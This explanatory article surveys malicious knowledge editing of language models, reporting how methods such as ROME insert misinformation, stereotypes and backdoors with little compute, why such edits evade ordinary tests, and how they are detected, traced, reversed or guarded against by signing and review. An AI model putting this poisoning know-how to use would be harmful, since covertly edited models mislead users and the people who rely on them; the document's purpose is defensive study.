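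To test for bias, the researchers inserted a single stereotyped sentence into the model, for example that poor performers in maths are female. They then described a girl and a boy in a maths class, without revealing which one performed poorly, and asked the model for the poor performer's gender. After ROME edits, the share of Llama3-8b's answers that matched the stereotype rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. These percentages are rough, as they are consistent with test sets of only 25 and 27 questions. Inserting a sentence about gender also increased biased answers to questions about race, religion and sexual orientation.

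These edits barely changed scores on ordinary tests. Llama3-8b answered 62.4% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly before editing and 61.1% after ROME inserted misinformation. After ROME edits that corrected false answers, it scored 59.9%, so a user could not tell a malicious edit from an honest one by these scores.

### Why edits might appeal to an attacker

Youssef and colleagues argue in a position paper that knowledge edits suit attackers because they take little compute, are easy to make and are hard to notice. Many methods need only one example of the new fact, and people with little programming experience can use them through free software libraries. ROME changes at most 1% of a model's weights, and the edited model runs as fast as before.

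Edited models are also easy to share, since platforms such as Hugging Face let people upload them without checking the changes. The researchers imagine a model advertised as better at summarising news. It might indeed summarise news better but also contain edits that favour a political view. If a journalist used it, its false claims could reach readers who didn't know a language model was involved.

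The misuse cases the paper lists come from research experiments and include backdoors, misinformation and bias. Researchers have also used edits to weaken models' safety training.

One objection is that editing can ruin a model. Some single ROME edits made models collapse, and long series of edits undid earlier edits and eventually made the models unusable. Youssef and colleagues reply that later versions of ROME avoid much of this damage. An attacker who wants to spread one false claim may also not need a long series of edits.

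Another objection is that most people use commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. The researchers answer that newsrooms and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that a company's own employees could edit a commercial model. This shows that some people are exposed, but not how often such attacks happen.

### False facts in multi-step reasoning

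A false fact can do more harm if the model also draws conclusions from it. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model that used this fact consistently would also place the tower in Italy. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,000 questions that each required at least two steps. The table gives results for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Where the new fact goes | Edited fact recalled | Final answer fits the edit, before | Final answer fits the edit, after |
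|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Weights of one layer | 100% | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| MEMIT | Weights of several layers | 92.0% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| IKE | Prompt | 55.9% | 13.8% | 30.1% |
| WISE | Separate memory | 100% | 13.3% | 47.9% |

After a ROME edit, the model recalled the false fact every time, but its final answer was consistent with that fact in only about a fifth of the questions. This figure is generous because a question counted as a success if any of several phrasings produced the expected answer. The weak effect on reasoning fits the suspicion that some edits work through shortcuts. It also lets users expose such edits by finding contradictions, such as the model placing the Eiffel Tower in both Rome and France, but only if they already suspect the right fact.

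Mao and colleagues could not change the weights of commercial models such as GPT-4, so they supplied the false facts from outside the model. The most effective method reached about 70% on multi-step questions with both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. With DeepSeek-R1, this fell to 46% as the number of edited cases rose from 1 to 3,000. The researchers conclude that stronger models can be more vulnerable. However, a model that reasons well from supplied information will also reason well from a user's honest update.

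Edits about real changes in the world affected the models' reasoning more than edits about invented ones. With ROME on Llama3-8B, 45.6% of final answers were consistent with the edit for real changes, compared with 21.0% for invented ones. Mao and colleagues suggest that models accept plausible facts more easily. But about 76% of the questions about real changes took only two steps, compared with 38% of those about invented changes, so easier questions may explain part of the difference.

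The benchmark also casts doubt on how precise the edits are. Locality after ROME edits was only 41.7% on Llama3-8B, so most of the other answers tested had changed. Yet scores on general tests barely changed, perhaps because those tests were less related to the edited facts. The general scores for biased edits match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

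### Recognising an edit from the answers

In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to recognise edits without a saved copy of the weights to compare with. They trained classifiers to tell apart unedited answers, honest updates and four types of harmful edit: misinformation, bias, offensive content and misleading advice on behaviour. Some classifiers used the model's activations, which requires access to its internals. Others used only the text of the question and answer, or that text plus the probabilities of the output words.

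The best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time. Unedited facts were the hardest type to recognise, and the classifiers tended to label them as edited. These errors matter because almost all of a model's facts are likely to be unedited. If 100 facts out of 100,000 had harmful edits and a classifier were wrong about 14% of both edited and unedited facts, it would catch 86 of the edits but also raise 13,986 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 164 would be correct.

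The classifiers may also rely on the text itself rather than on traces of editing. Those that read only the question and answer had F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.82. A classifier can recognise an offensive sentence by its wording, whether it came from an edit or from ordinary training.

Training a classifier requires labelled examples of edits, and a defender may not know which method an attacker used. Mao and colleagues report that detectors generalise poorly to unfamiliar methods. Li and colleagues are more optimistic, because their two best classifiers kept over 60% of their performance in 111 of 144 comparisons across methods. But that threshold is low, since a classifier whose F1 score fell from 0.8 to 0.5 would still meet it.

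### Tracing and reversing an edit from the weights

A person who looks for malicious edits by checking a model's answers has to ask about the right fact. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, avoided this need by working from the edited weights. They made 600 edits with known answers, then trained other weights in the model so that the model would output the inserted answer when given the edited matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. This method identified the inserted answer for 88.5% to 99.7% of new edits, depending on the model and the version of the ROME editing method.

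The inserted answer narrows the search but does not identify the whole fact. Someone who recovers "microchips" still has to find out that the edit was about vaccines. The method also needs a training set of known edits for each model.

To reverse an edit, the researchers split the edited matrix into simpler components, ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

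An edit has to be strong to override the original answer, so it often dominates the largest components. The method removes the first $k$ of them and keeps the rest. A small invented example shows how this works:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{edit}} \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{remove largest}} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

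The edit added 9 to the first entry. Removing the largest component deletes both the added 9 and the original 1. A real matrix has many more components, so each one matters less, but removing the false answer still does not guarantee that the original answer returns.

The researchers tested this on 310 ROME edits and compared the next word each model produced. The table shows the results with the best $k$ for each model.

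| Model | Original answer returned | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

They found the best $k$ by comparing the answers with those of the original model. A defender without the original cannot make this comparison and might choose a worse value. Even so, given these results, Mao and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they say that weight changes are difficult to reverse without the original model.

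The same components can help reveal whether someone has edited a model. When the researchers varied $k$ from 0 to 15, GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations of a text when its weights had been edited and 1.37 when they had not. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 (1.84 against 1.36), so it would be harder to tell whether a single model had been edited.

Removing whole components also erases honest corrections. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore shrink only the parts of the largest components that affect selected facts. In one test, they made 100 ROME edits to GPT2-XL and tried to reverse 50. The model then agreed with the original model on 96% of those 50 facts and kept its edited answer on 74% of the other 50. Removing the components entirely preserved only 21% of the edits they wanted to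 keep.

The method worked less well on Llama 3 8B with MEMIT edits, where the figures were 59% and 55%. Simply editing the selected facts back reversed just as many and preserved 77% of the other edits. Selective reversal also requires a list of the harmful edits, which brings back the problem of detecting them.

Old answers can also return without any change to the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, trained a reusable signal that, when added to the input, steers an edited model towards its earlier answers. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered 80.07% of edited facts not used in training. This suggests that edits often suppress a fact without erasing it. An auditor could use the signal to look for hidden changes, but it could also recover private information that an edit was meant to remove.

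### Signed model files

Model signing checks the model's files, so it does not depend on finding a question that exposes an edit. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file changes. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, the software puts the hashes in a manifest, a list of all the model's files. The publisher signs the model with a private key, and the user checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. Changing even one weight produces a mismatch, however well the edited model does on other tests.

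Signing a model is useful because, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes, the team that trains a model is often not the one that deploys it. An OpenSSF working group released version 1.0 of a signing tool in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as suitable for models of any format and size. A common specification followed in June, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it. NVIDIA reports that it now signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) offers guidance for producers and users of models.

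A valid signature shows that the files match what the signer released, but not that the model's facts are true. If an employee inserts a false fact before the company signs the model, every later signature check will still pass. An attacker can also sign an edited model with a different key and publish it under a similar name, so users have to know whose signature to expect. Signature checks also cannot detect a false statement in the prompt, because it leaves the files unchanged.

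People who use a model over the internet usually cannot check its files. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif claims that no production system signs individual outputs to show which version of a model produced them. The proposal describes a chain of signatures from the training data to each answer, but it is an individual draft, not an agreed standard.

### Who may authorise a change

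Technical checks can reveal that a model has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was legitimate. Youssef and colleagues make three proposals in their position paper. Platforms could verify that a published model really results from the training its publisher claims. They could also award a badge to publishers who disclose their edits, though an attacker could decline to take part or disclose only some edits. Most ambitiously, developers could train models so that any edit made without a private key damages the model's general abilities. The researchers admit that this may be hard, and an employee with the key could still misuse it.

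A simpler safeguard is to require a second person to review each edit. If a hospital wants to correct a drug dose in its model, a pharmacist could compare the new answer with the official guidance, then try rephrasing the question and asking related ones. A log could record the old and new answers, the reason for the edit, who approved it and the hashes of both versions of the model. If the dose later proved wrong, the hospital could find the edit and restore the earlier files. The log needs protection from intruders, as does any saved copy of the model.

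Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. A company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded model would therefore have reason to check where the model came from.

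These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 15 will cover only high-risk systems, which usually excludes chatbots that answer general questions.
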